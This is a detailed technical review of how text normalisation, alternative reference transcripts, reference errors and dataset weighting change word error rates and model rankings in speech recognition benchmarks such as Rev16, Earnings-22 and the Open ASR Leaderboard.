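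The CallHome and Switchboard references contain many contractions, and only Whisper's normaliser treated "you're" and "you are" as the same. The newspaper text in WSJ contains many numbers and sums of money, and only Whisper's normaliser matched "sixty-eight million dollars" with "$68 million".

Cleaning the text can be fair even if it helps Whisper more than other models. A model trained on spelled-out text will rarely write "$68 million", so without a rule for numbers, Whisper loses points for formatting that such a model rarely produces. The case for ignoring the difference between contractions and their full forms is weaker, because "you're" and "you are" sound different, and a linguist might want the transcript to show which one the speaker said.

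WSJ, CallHome and Switchboard also don't explain Whisper's strong results on unfamiliar speech. Leaving out these three datasets increases Whisper large-v2's average lead over wav2vec 2.0 Large from 16.5 to 17.9 points. Even with the normaliser, NVIDIA's large CTC model did better than Whisper large-v2 on all three. With greedy decoding, its WERs were 2.1%, 11.3% and 8.2%, compared with 3.9%, 17.6% and 13.8% for Whisper. The normaliser check is limited because it used only one alternative, and the two normalisers may share some biases.

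### How much formatting matters on earnings calls

For Earnings25, Jiang and colleagues scored every transcript in four ways, which shows how much of the WER comes from formatting. They used the text-cleaning rules in NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit instead of Whisper's. The table gives the results for the full calls.

| Scoring | Whisper large-v2, WER (%) | Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2, WER (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
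| Raw text | 14.0 | 10.8 | 3.2 |
| NeMo normalisation only | 13.4 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Lower case, no punctuation | 8.4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| All of these | 8.0 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

Full cleaning removes about 43% of each model's raw WER. Most of that reduction comes from removing capitals and punctuation, because a program scoring raw text treats "revenue" and "revenue," as different words and so counts a missing comma as a wrong word. This step lowers Whisper's WER by 5.6 points, while NeMo's rules alone lower it by only 0.6.

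Parakeet has a lower WER than Whisper under every method. Full cleaning shrinks the gap from 3.2 to 1.9 points, but Parakeet's WER is 23% lower than Whisper's on the raw text and 24% lower after full cleaning. Cleaning reduces both models' WER by about the same proportion, probably because both write capitals and punctuation.

On other recordings, cleaning the text can change which model scores better. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) tested six versions of Whisper on speech from aircraft cockpits. On the raw text, the large model had a WER of 68.5% and the turbo model 70.2%. With Whisper's English normaliser, these fell to 52.1% and 48.9%, putting turbo ahead. A buyer who cared only about the words would have chosen the wrong model from the raw scores. The basic rules alone gave 52.2% for large and 49.5% for turbo, so here too,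 capitals and punctuation accounted for most of the change.

### Listing acceptable alternatives

A scoring tool can also avoid counting formatting differences without rewriting both texts. For Earnings-21, Del Rio and colleagues used Rev's *fstalign*, an alignment tool that can accept several versions of a word or phrase in the reference. It counts no error if the hypothesis matches any of them.

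The alternatives come from a general list of common variants and from labels on individual words in the reference. The general list includes "gonna" for "going to" and "I will" for "I'll". If the reference labels "2021" as a year, the tool also accepts "twenty twenty one" and "two thousand twenty one". These word-specific alternatives affect about 5.0% of the reference tokens in Earnings-21. The general list matters much less, typically affecting 0.3% of the potential disagreements between transcripts.

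Five per cent of the tokens is as large as the gap between the best and worst systems in 2021, when the WERs of the four commercial systems and Rev's two models ranged from 12.8% to 17.8%. A system that wrote all of its numbers in an unexpected format could therefore have fallen from first to last without mishearing any more words.

The labels also provide context that general rewriting rules lack. Qodo's *Testing English Text Normalization Components in OpenAI Whisper* reproduces OpenAI's tests, one of which requires "five twenty four" to become "524". In an earnings call, the phrase could be a time, a price of $5.24 or the number 524. Someone labelling the reference can listen to the call and list only the versions that fit. But someone has to label each new test set, and a correct version that nobody listed still counts as an error.

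Newer tools take the same approach. For example, asr_eval's *Alignments and WER* describes a program that aligns a transcript with a reference containing several options. Allowing several options is also useful for languages without a fixed spelling. *SN-WER* (2026), which deals with Indian languages written in more than one script, cites a 2015 proposal of this kind.

Scores from the two approaches are not directly comparable. Google's system had a WER of 17.8% on Earnings-21 in 2021, and Whisper large-v2 had 9.7% on the same calls a year later. Del Rio and colleagues scored Google's system with fstalign, and Radford and colleagues scored Whisper with their own normaliser, so part of the eight-point difference may come from the scoring.

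### Real errors that the rules hide

A rule that removes harmless differences can also hide mistakes. Whisper's normaliser deletes "mhm" from both the reference transcript and the model's output. If an analyst asks whether a forecast still stands and the finance director answers "mhm", a model that leaves out the answer receives no penalty, even though its transcript doesn't show that the director agreed.

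*ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (2026) tested how normalising transcripts affects programs that label what each utterance does in a conversation, such as asking a question or acknowledging a statement. Heavy normalisation made the labels less accurate. On one dataset, most of the harm disappeared when the rules kept short responses such as "uh-huh", and removing ordinary fillers had a less consistent effect. This suggests that evaluators can delete "um" fairly safely but should keep words that listeners use to respond.

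The normaliser deletes bracketed text because many references contain notes such as "[laughter]" that nobody spoke. It applies the same rule to the hypothesis, so if a model invents "(upbeat music)" during a silence, the normaliser removes the hallucination before scoring. The rule can also penalise a correct transcript. If an executive says "profit, excluding the impairment, rose" and the model puts the middle phrase in round brackets, the normaliser removes those three words from the hypothesis and the scorer counts three deletions.

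Some users also need a particular format. *Preference-ASR* (2026) tests whether models follow instructions about style, such as writing "22nd" instead of "twenty second". Standard normalisation removes this difference, so the benchmark's scoring program switches off any rule that conflicts with the instruction. Normalised WER also leaves out punctuation errors, which may take an editor hours to fix if a company publishes its transcripts.

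### Languages other than English

Radford and colleagues wrote detailed rules only for English because they lacked the linguistic knowledge to do the same for every language. For most other languages, the normaliser removes bracketed text, lowercases the rest, and replaces symbols, punctuation and marks with spaces. "Marks" is a category in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, and it includes the vowel signs in many Asian scripts.

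The normaliser's rule breaks words apart. In an example from Manohar and colleagues, it splits a two-word Malayalam sentence meaning "this is an example" into five fragments, most of them without their vowels. The problem does not affect Finnish because the normaliser first combines each letter and its accent into a single character, which Unicode classes as a letter.

Breaking up words lowers the WER in two ways. A wrong vowel sign no longer counts as an error, because the rule deletes vowel signs from both texts. The reference also contains more "words", so each remaining error adds less to the rate. If a model gets one consonant wrong in a word that splits into four fragments, its error rate on that word falls from 100% to 25%.

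Manohar and colleagues measured the effect with Whisper small and versions of it that other developers had fine-tuned for each language. They tested the models on FLEURS, a multilingual set of read sentences.

| Language | Fall in WER with normalisation, original model (points) | Fall in WER, fine-tuned model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
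| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

In Malayalam, the original model's WER fell from 287.4% to 135.2%. These reductions are partly legitimate, because the raw scores also count punctuation, as they do in English. But punctuation is unlikely to explain why the reductions are so much larger in the Indian languages. Meta and AssemblyAI have used the same normalisation to evaluate their own models, so the problem affects more than Whisper's published results. It also affects Bengali, so even Whisper large-v2's WER of 103.4% in that language may be too low.

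European languages have a less severe problem with numbers, which is that the basic rules leave "1984" and its spelled-out form as different text. Kacprzak and Fraś tested this in Polish, where a number's form changes with its grammatical role and "1984" takes four words. Using European Parliament speeches, they compared Whisper large-v3, which mostly writes digits, with NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2, which mostly writes words.

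| Polish reference | Whisper large-v3, WER (%) | Canary-1B-v2, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as words | 7.85 | 7.95 |
| Numbers mostly as digits | 7.16 | 8.20 |
| Numbers as words, then number rules applied to both texts | 6.97 | 7.51 |

Whisper's lead is 0.1 percentage points against one reference and 1.0 against the other, although the speech and the models' output are the same. When numbers are normalised in both the reference and the output, the lead is about half a point. Kacprzak and Fraś also prompted Whisper to spell out its numbers. Against the reference with numbers as words, the prompt lowered the WER from 7.85% to 7.52%. After number normalisation, the WER was higher with the prompt (7.23%) than without it (6.97%), so the apparent improvement came from formatting.

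Researchers have since written rules for more languages. Kacprzak and Fraś published a number normaliser for Polish. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of African speech that mixes languages, has a separate normaliser for each of its 12 languages, because general rules ignore or damage local spelling. *mu-bench* uses a language model to normalise text in many languages. This avoids writing rules for each language, but the model could also correct a real transcription error while tidying the format.

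Voice of India (2026) lists valid spellings for 15 Indian languages instead of rewriting the text. Its measure, Orthographically Informed WER, compares the model's output with a lattice, a reference that branches wherever more than one spelling is acceptable. The method is similar to fstalign's but handles variation in the language itself as well as differences in number format.

### What the Open ASR Leaderboard uses and what to report

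The Open ASR Leaderboard uses a normaliser based on Whisper's. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that models and datasets follow different conventions, so the organisers remove punctuation and capitals and convert spellings to American English. The normaliser also converts numbers to digits and deletes fillers. Deleting fillers matters on earnings calls because the references include them and some models leave them out. Repetitions and false starts remain in the text, so a model that removes them is still penalised.

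The leaderboard's rules differ from OpenAI's. Hugging Face's published version of the code extends the list of fillers from six to 20, including "hum", which is also an ordinary English word. It joins abbreviations that a model has written with spaces, so "b b c" becomes "bbc", and corrects the problem with "10 a.m." that Kacprzak and Fraś found in the original. It also merges common spelling variants of names. Merging them is reasonable for an overall WER, since many variants sound the same, but it would hide some of the errors that an entity WER is meant to measure.

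In the same code, the rules for other languages remove accents by default. The German words "schön" (beautiful) and "schon" (already) become identical, so confusing them isn't counted as an error. For Hindi, the leaderboard now uses lattices and Orthographically Informed WER, according to *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues).

A report that names the Whisper normaliser should also give the software version and specify whether it used the English or the basic rules, since multilingual models often come with both. It should state how the scoring handled capitals, punctuation, numbers, fillers and bracketed text, and whether it rewrote both transcripts or accepted listed alternatives. QCRI's *ASR Leaderboard*, which ranks models on Arabic and English, publishes its normalisation steps next to the scores, including which Arabic letters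 it treats as the same.

Scoring also needs a rule for transcripts that are empty after normalisation, which happens when a model writes nothing or only "um". If the scoring program skips these clips, the missed speech doesn't count against the model. *AfriSwitch* inserts a placeholder so that the clip counts as completely wrong. It also publishes its full list of fillers.

The models' raw output is the most useful thing to publish, because other researchers can then apply any cleaning rules they like. Del Rio and colleagues released the commercial systems' transcripts of Earnings-21 and their lists of accepted number formats, so anyone can score those 2021 systems and current systems by the same rules.

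## How the choice of reference transcript changes the result

One transcriber may write down every "um" and restarted phrase, while another leaves them out. Normalisation can make "$68 million" match "sixty-eight million dollars", but it can't determine which words belong in a transcript. WER counts every difference from the reference as the model's error, so the choice of reference can change which of two models scores better.

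### Why careful transcribers disagree

Rev's transcribers lightly edit transcripts for readability by default, but Rev also sells verbatim transcripts. Both styles are legitimate, and each involves many smaller choices.

Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, define transcription style as the choices people make when there are several reasonable ways to write down the audio. A transcriber may write "gonna" or "going to", mark a broken-off word or ignore it, and keep a speaker's dialect grammar or standardise it. The researchers compared four professional transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL interviews, one from the linguists who made the corpus, two from the transcription company Rev and one from another company, Amberscript. They ordered verbatim text from both companies, yet the WER between any two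 of the transcripts was between 10% and 20%. Using a different transcript as the reference changed the WERs of the ASR systems they tested by about 5%.

Spontaneous speech gives transcribers more of these choices than rehearsed speech. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, compared verbatim transcripts with cleaned versions that kept all the content words. The two versions differed by a WER of 3.7% on TED talks and 12.1% on AMI meetings. Whisper's WER on the talks was 5.7% against one version and 7.3% against the other, although it missed 3.8% of the content words in both cases.

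On the meetings, Wagner and colleagues attribute about 60% of Whisper's WER to style. That share may be too high, because they subtract the missing content words from the WER and count everything left as style, including any words Whisper output that nobody said.

People reading aloud rarely restart a sentence or talk over someone else, so transcribers have less to disagree about. But the only reader in *Beyond Word Error Rate* departed from the script in 85 of 106 messages, adding, dropping or changing 4.2% of the words.

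According to Heuser and colleagues, transcription companies commonly split a long recording among several people to deliver it on time, so the transcript's style can change partway through a podcast.

### Scoring against two transcripts at once

In December 2024, McNamara and colleagues proposed accepting both styles. For Rev16, they took the original verbatim transcripts and ordered a second, non-verbatim set from Rev. They did the same for a random ten hours of Earnings-22. Their method has three steps:

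1. Align the two human transcripts word by word.
2. Build a graph that follows a single path where the transcripts agree and branches where they differ.
3. Align the model's transcript with the graph and score it against the path that fits best.

Suppose a podcast guest says "I mean, I, I think we should, um, we should wait till spring". The table shows the two human transcripts and a model's output, divided where the graph branches.

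| | Branch | Agreed | Branch | Agreed | Branch | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | i mean i | i think we should | um we should | wait | till | spring |
| Non-verbatim | – | i think we should | – | wait | until | spring |
| Model | – | i think we should | um we should | wait | until | spring |

The model's output has three deletions and one substitution against the 13-word verbatim transcript, a WER of 31%. Against the seven-word non-verbatim transcript, it has three insertions, a WER of 43%. The graph contains a path that matches the output exactly, so using both references together gives a WER of 0%.

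McNamara and colleagues also calculate a score that they call GOLD WER, which uses only the stretches where the two transcribers agreed:

GOLD WER = errors in the agreed stretches / reference words in the agreed stretches

In the example, the transcripts agree on six words, and the model gets all six right. Choosing one style over the other at a branch does not affect the score on this measure.

### Why another reference cannot make the best match worse

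Let R be the set of human transcripts and S the set of all word sequences that the graph accepts. Every human transcript is itself a path through the graph, so S contains everything in R. For a model's transcript h and any human transcript r in R,

min over s in S of WER(h, s) ≤ min over k in R of WER(h, k) ≤ WER(h, r)

When evaluators score a system against whichever reference transcript gives the lowest error rate, adding a third or fourth transcript can lower that rate but can't raise it.

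The inequality assumes that the program finds the path with the lowest WER. Scoring programs usually look for the path with the fewest errors instead, which can be a different one. In the example, a program choosing between the two complete human transcripts would pick the non-verbatim one because it gives three errors rather than four, even though its WER is higher because the text is shorter. With an exact search, adding a reference can't increase the number of errors, but it can occasionally increase the WER.

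Rev's fstalign doesn't guarantee an exact search, which McNamara and colleagues blame for the one result that breaks their inequality, Canary's score on Earnings-22.

Sedukhin and Kostin (2026) describe an exact method in *asr_eval*. Their program fills in a table with a row for each word in the branching reference and a column for each word in the hypothesis. It calculates the fewest possible errors at each cell from the values in the cells that can come next. A 9,000-word call needs at least 81 million cells. Annotators can also mark unclear speech with a wildcard that matches any words. To limit the effect of a repetition loop, the program counts a run of more than four insertions as four.

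### One system, four scores on Rev16

McNamara and colleagues ran OpenAI's speech recognition service on Rev16 in March 2024 and scored the same output in several ways. The first five rows use the verbatim reference and apply the cleaning rules cumulatively.

| Reference and cleaning | WER (%) | Insertions (%) | Deletions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim, no cleaning | 11.21 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| + remove "uh", "um" and variants | 10.39 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
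| + Whisper's English normaliser | 10.31 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| + remove stutters and repetitions | 9.56 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| + remove phrases such as "you know" | 9.23 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Non-verbatim, no cleaning | 9.62 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Both references | 5.45 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Together, the cleaning rules lowered the WER by two points, mostly by reducing deletions. Many of the remaining deletions were matters of style, such as repetitions of three or more words and crosstalk that the transcriber wrote down and the system skipped. More rules could remove some of these, but they could also delete meaningful words. For example, the last rule deletes "like" and "so", which aren't always fillers.

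Scoring against the non-verbatim reference lowers deletions to 2.7% but raises insertions to 4.6%, because the system kept words that the transcriber had edited out. The system's output falls between the verbatim and non-verbatim styles, so scoring against either reference alone counts some acceptable choices as errors. Scoring against both references reduces the WER to about half of the original 11.21%.

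A more permissive test always gives a lower error rate, so the drop alone doesn't show that the errors no longer counted were harmless. The GOLD WER of 4.43% is stronger evidence, because the agreed stretches have only one accepted version. McNamara and colleagues conclude that existing reports probably overestimate by a significant amount how many content errors the best systems make.

But the passages where the transcripts agree are also easier, since people tend to disagree where speech is messy or unclear. GOLD WER leaves out the disputed passages. The agreed ones contain 93% of the words scored for OpenAI's system, and the published figures imply a WER of roughly 19% on the rest, even though the scoring there accepts either of two versions.

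### How the reference reverses the ranking

Rev's service lets users choose verbatim or non-verbatim output. The researchers tested both, along with OpenAI's service and three open NVIDIA models.

| System on Rev16 | Verbatim reference, WER (%) | Non-verbatim reference | Both references | GOLD WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev, verbatim output | 8.03 | 12.33 | 5.43 | 4.35 |
| Rev, non-verbatim output | 12.47 | 7.06 | 5.24 | 4.29 |
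| OpenAI | 11.21 | 9.62 | 5.45 | 4.43 |
| Parakeet-CTC-1.1B | 12.02 | 12.90 | 7.25 | 6.10 |
| Canary-1B | 13.19 | 13.87 | 9.00 | 7.90 |
| Parakeet-TDT-1.1B | 12.90 | 13.91 | 9.08 | 8.00 |

Rev's verbatim output has a word error rate 3.2 points lower than OpenAI's when scored against the verbatim reference, but 2.7 points higher when scored against the non-verbatim one. When both references are used, the two are tied, with a difference of 0.02 points, or about 37 errors in over 180,000 words. A company that published only a verbatim comparison could truthfully report a large lead, even though almost all of it comes from matching the reference's style.

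The same effect appears between Rev's own two outputs. They differ by four to five points on either single reference, and the better output on one reference is the worse on the other. When both references are used, they differ by only 0.2 points. The NVIDIA models still trail the other systems on GOLD WER, so style doesn't explain the whole gap.

On the Earnings-22 subset, using both references changes the winner.

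| System on ten hours of Earnings-22 | Verbatim reference, WER (%) | Non-verbatim reference | Both references | GOLD WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev, verbatim output | 7.74 | 14.57 | 6.35 | 5.86 |
| Rev, non-verbatim output | 14.06 | 5.37 | 5.29 | 4.62 |
| OpenAI | 13.11 | 6.41 | 4.50 | 3.83 |

A Rev output has the lowest WER against each reference transcript alone, but OpenAI has the lowest when both are used together. McNamara and colleagues interpret this as Rev best capturing the transcripts' style and OpenAI best capturing their content. Because OpenAI's output mixes styles, it also benefits more from a graph that allows switching between transcripts, but its lead on GOLD WER suggests that switching isn't the main reason it does best with both.

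### Rev's two roles and the limits of the method

McNamara and colleagues work for Rev, which sold one of the tested services and produced all the reference transcripts. They acknowledge that the references are probably biased slightly towards Rev's models, because the transcribers came from the same pool as those whose work trained the models. A competitor came first on Earnings-22 under the new measure, which is evidence against a large bias.

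Using two transcripts from one company can't remove all the bias. Both follow Rev's conventions, so the graph has no branch for a choice that only another company's transcribers would make. Heuser and colleagues, some of whom also work for Rev, found that Rev's ASR output and human transcripts were the most similar to each other. They also found that Rev's system did worse against Amberscript's transcripts than against the others. But Whisper showed a similar trend, so the poor match with Amberscript can't be due only to Rev's house style.

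The number of scored words also varies by model, because a path through the fuller transcript contains more words. On Rev16, Parakeet-CTC's best path had 184,918 words and OpenAI's had 182,711, a difference of 1.2%. Dividing OpenAI's errors by the larger number would lower its WER from 5.45% to about 5.38%. This change of about 0.07 percentage points hardly matters for most comparisons, but it is larger than the gap between OpenAI and Rev's verbatim output. On GOLD WER, the difference in word counts is only 0.3%.

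Paths that combine the two transcripts may be sentences that nobody would write. The three branches in the earlier example give eight sentences, only two of which come from a transcriber. McNamara and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping each run of differing words together as one branch. When they branched at every word instead, WER fell further, but the graph accepted "i'm guessing this is i'm imagine you had to guess". They did not ask people to judge whether the remaining combinations were plausible.

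Accepting combinations also lets a model keep half the fillers and drop the rest without penalty. A court reporter or linguist might find such a transcript unusable. For comparing models built for one consistent style, McNamara and colleagues recommend the score with both references over GOLD WER, because GOLD WER could hide style-specific errors. Neither score replaces a test on a verbatim reference for someone who needs every word.

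Adding a second transcript can also make a transcriber's mistake count as correct. If one transcriber correctly writes "fifteen" and the other writes "fifty", the graph accepts both. McNamara and colleagues suggest that with three or more transcripts, a vote or weighting could correct such errors. Cost is an obstacle, since even two transcripts are likely to cost twice as much as one.

### Tests with two references from outside Rev

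*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026), a study with no connection to Rev, reports similar reversals. The study tested 11 models on 3,430 short clips from interviews with people who stutter. One reference was verbatim, and the other gave the speaker's intended words without the disfluencies. The table shows the five models with the lowest WERs on the intended reference.

| Model | Type | Intended reference, WER (%) | Rank | Verbatim reference, WER (%) | Rank |
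|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | Encoder-decoder | 13.9 | 1 | 22.0 | 2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 16.1 | 2 | 25.0 | 3 |
| NVIDIA Conformer | Transducer | 23.8 | 3 | 28.3 | 6 |
| NVIDIA Fast Conformer | CTC | 25.6 | 4 | 25.5 | 4 |
| NVIDIA Conformer | CTC | 27.4 | 5 | 17.2 | 1 |

Toyin and colleagues suggest that architecture contributes. A decoder that has learned ordinary language tends to leave out a repeated syllable, while a CTC model follows the sound more closely. The evidence is mixed, because the Fast Conformer is also a CTC model and does equally well on both references. It is clearer that Canary would better suit someone dictating an article, and that the CTC model in the last row would better suit a speech therapist who needs a record of the stutters.

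Some commercial services offer a choice of transcript style, which can change the score more than switching to a different service. *Beyond Word Error Rate* scored dictated messages against the script the speaker meant to follow. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had a WER of 6.9% with its default verbatim output and 3.9% in a mode that removes fillers and false starts. A similar option reduced the WER of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime from 12.8% to 5.1%. Gemini's mode also changes formatting, which may explain part of its improvement, because the test counted "seven" in place of "7" as an error.

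Training can also teach a model one dataset's transcription conventions. Sedukhin and Kostin trained Whisper medium on a Russian collection of voice messages and re-annotated 500 of its test clips to allow several accepted transcriptions. After 800 training steps, WER had improved by around 3% on the original references, whichever normaliser they tried, but had not improved on the new ones. The model seems to have learned how that dataset's annotators wrote things down, without getting better at recognising speech.

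### Mistakes in reference transcripts

Some differences between a model's output and the reference transcript are the human transcriber's errors. In the 2021 Earnings-21 paper, Del Rio and colleagues reported that spot checks had found Rev's transcripts highly accurate. When Durmus and colleagues checked clips from Earnings-22, which Rev transcribed in the same way, they found many mistakes and corrected 411 words. One original transcript called a company's chief financial officer the "CSO" and left out the officer's name. In the same passage, the transcriber marked the words "will give you an overview of the third quarter and" as inaudible. A model that transcribed those ten words correctly would be scored as making ten errors.

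These clips all contain names, so errors are probably less frequent in the rest of Earnings-22. Durmus and colleagues published no WERs on the uncorrected clips.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released corrected transcripts for parts of Earnings-22 and VoxPopuli in February 2026. Its *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) shows how much such corrections can change scores.

| Test set | Audio | Average change in WER | Largest fall | Smallest fall or rise |
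|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings-22 subset | 6 recordings, 115 minutes | −5.6 points | Qwen3 ASR Flash, −7.7 | No model rose |
| VoxPopuli subset | 628 clips, 119 minutes | −3.5 points | Rev AI, −5.4 | Google Chirp 2, +1.4 |

Correcting the reference transcripts of Earnings-22 recordings lowered the WER of NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 by 7.4 points to 4.9%, removing about 60% of its measured errors. The effect also varied between models. On VoxPopuli, correction changed the difference between Rev AI's and Chirp 2's WERs by 6.8 points, more than enough to change a ranking. Random mistakes in a reference should penalise all models about equally, so a change this large suggests that the original transcripts suited some models better than others.

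Fixing mistakes accounts for only part of the fall on Earnings-22. Artificial Analysis also removed word fragments, such as "evac-" before "evacuate", because transcribing them is ambiguous. Rev's verbatim style keeps these fragments, so removing them changes the style and helps any model that leaves them out. The company also introduced a new text normaliser in the same release and does not specify whether it used the normaliser to score both versions. Six recordings are too few to show how much correcting all 119 hours would change the scores.

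According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, the corrected transcripts are still in their first version, although the company updated its normaliser in April and May 2026. The company instructs models to transcribe verbatim if they accept instructions, which reduces their style mismatch but gives them an advantage over models whose style users can't control.

*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) also corrected the references for an older benchmark, a well-known set of telephone calls, and changed the official scoring method. Together, the two changes greatly reduced word error rates. Commercial systems scored below 5%, and the record for a research system fell to 2.3%. These figures don't show how much of the reduction came from the corrected references.

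Comparing several models' transcripts with the reference is a quick way to find passages where the reference may be wrong. Sedukhin and Kostin display the transcripts side by side, and if many models differ from the reference in the same way, an annotator listens again. *Beyond Word Error Rate* used a similar procedure to transcribe what its speaker had said, with a person accepting or rejecting each proposed change. This method is less likely to find places where the models and the reference share a mistake, so it tends to miss reference errors that make the models look more accurate than they are.

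Some references are too poor to repair this way. Artificial Analysis dropped AMI's distant-microphone recordings from its benchmark because correcting the transcripts would have required too many judgment calls. Errors in the references may therefore account for an unknown part of Whisper's high WER on those recordings.

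## How rankings change between short and long test sets

Rankings on the Open ASR Leaderboard change a great deal between short and long recordings, even though every system is scored with the same text normaliser and reference transcripts. The short English track averages the WERs on eight sets of clips, two from LibriSpeech and one each from AMI, Earnings-22, GigaSpeech, SPGISpeech, TED-LIUM and VoxPopuli. The long track uses whole recordings from Earnings-21, Earnings-22, TED-LIUM and CORAAL. The table shows some of the results Srivastav and colleagues published in March 2026, except Whisper's short-track score, which is from their October 2025 version.

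| System | Short track, WER (%) | Long track, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42 (1st) | 9.73 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63 (4th) | 11.2 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83 (7th) | 7.32 (1st) |
| RevAI Fusion | 7.12 | Just under 9.73 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44 | 11.2 |

Cohere's average is 1.8 times as high on the long track as on the short one, while ElevenLabs' is only a quarter higher. RevAI Fusion is 1.7 points behind Cohere on the short track but slightly ahead on the long one. Canary Qwen leads Whisper by 1.8 points on the short track but has no lead on the long one. Someone who used only the short-track results to choose a system for hour-long meetings would have passed over the best one on the long track.

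### Whether length causes the changes

The short and long tracks use different datasets, so the rankings don't by themselves show that Cohere Transcribe and Canary Qwen handle long audio badly. The October 2025 version of the paper shows how much the choice of datasets matters. Its long track had only three sets: Earnings-21, Earnings-22 and TED-LIUM.

| System, October 2025 | Short track, WER (%) | Long track without CORAAL, WER (%) |
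|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | 6.88 | 4.33 |
| RevAI Fusion | 7.12 | 5.04 |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 6.91 | 5.08 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44 | 6.43 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40 | 6.68 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05 | 6.91 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer CTC Large | 8.96 | 11.14 |

Five of these seven systems had a lower WER on the long track than on the short one. The third version of the paper dropped the long track and the fourth restored it. In the March 2026 results, which include CORAAL, all five systems in the first table did worse on the long track.

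Whisper large-v3 is in both comparisons, and its long-track average rose from 6.43% to 11.2%. If its scores on the three older sets stayed the same, its WER on CORAAL must be about

4 × 11.2 − 3 × 6.43 = 25.5%

CORAAL would then account for more than half of Whisper's average. A similar calculation gives at most 23.8% for RevAI Fusion. The rise from the short track to the long one therefore seems to come largely from informal interviews in African American English, with overlapping speech and verbatim references, and much less from recording length.

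Rankings can also change when length stays the same. SPGISpeech and Earnings-22 both consist of earnings calls, and the short track uses clips from both. The documentation for Cohere Labs' *cohere-transcribe-03-2026* (2026) lists separate scores on the two datasets for the top systems as of 26 March.

| System | SPGISpeech clips, WER (%) | Earnings-22 clips, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 1.59 | 9.53 |
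| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 1.90 | 10.45 |
| Cohere Transcribe | 3.08 | 10.84 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 3.89 | 8.48 |

Granite ranks last of the four systems on SPGISpeech and first on Earnings-22. All four have error rates two to six times as high on Earnings-22, which has more varied accents and reference transcripts that keep disfluencies and sometimes contain mistakes. SPGISpeech also has a large public training portion, so a model may have learned its conventions. These differences are enough to change the ranking without any long audio.

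Length probably affects some of the results. In October, Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, a transducer, ranked first of the seven systems on clips but sixth on long recordings. Parakeet CTC 1.1B was 1.4 points behind it on clips and 0.2 points ahead on long recordings, which fits the earlier finding that transducers lose more accuracy than CTC models as audio gets longer. But the tracks also differ in content, which could favour one of these models, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

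Earnings25 keeps the kind of speech roughly constant. Jiang and colleagues tested four models on it, and the models ranked in the same order on its segments as on its full calls under every scoring method. Going from ten minutes to an hour evidently did little to distinguish these models. The test doesn't show whether rankings change between a ten-second clip and a ten-minute segment, where a system first has to join pieces or process longer audio than it was trained on.

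In November 2025, Srivastav and colleagues suggested that commercial systems led on long recordings because of domain tuning, custom chunking or other engineering for production use. Their March paper also lists a model's context size and how it handles disfluencies as possible causes. Of these, only chunking and context size relate directly to recording length.

The other two could matter as much. RevAI Fusion has an advantage in domain and style because Rev wrote the references for two of the four long sets. A model that leaves out disfluencies matches the references of LibriSpeech and SPGISpeech, which make up three of the eight short sets, but is penalized on Earnings-21, Earnings-22 and CORAAL, which are three of the four long sets.

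Earnings-22 and TED-LIUM appear in both tracks and would allow a closer comparison, but the paper gives only averages for the long track. Cohere's WER on the short Earnings-22 clips is 10.84%, already higher than its long-track average, so earnings calls are difficult for it even in short clips. TED-LIUM would be better for isolating the effect of length, because both tracks use a three-hour test portion, while the Earnings-22 clips cover only a small part of the calls.

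### What an average over datasets hides

The leaderboard gives every dataset the same weight, whatever its size. In the long track, the three hours of TED talks count as much as the 119 hours of Earnings-22, so an hour of TED talks affects the score about 40 times as much as an hour of earnings calls. In the short track, a quarter of the score comes from LibriSpeech, where the leading systems have little room to improve.

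Equal weighting is reasonable if each dataset represents an equally important use, but a different weighting can change the top of the short-track ranking. The table shows averages recalculated from the separate scores that Cohere Labs published.

| Way of averaging | Cohere | Zoom | Granite | Canary Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight sets equally | 5.42 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.63 |
| Without AMI | 5.03 | 4.82 | 5.10 | 4.98 |
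| Weighted by hours of audio | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Geometric mean | 4.27 | 4.29 | 4.62 | 4.42 |

Cohere ranks first when all test sets are weighted equally, but it drops to third, behind Zoom and Canary Qwen, when AMI's meetings are excluded. Weighting by hours also puts Zoom first, mainly because SPGISpeech provides 100 of the roughly 170 hours. Anyone transcribing earnings calls with varied accents might ignore all four rows and choose Granite, which has the lowest WER on the Earnings-22 clips.

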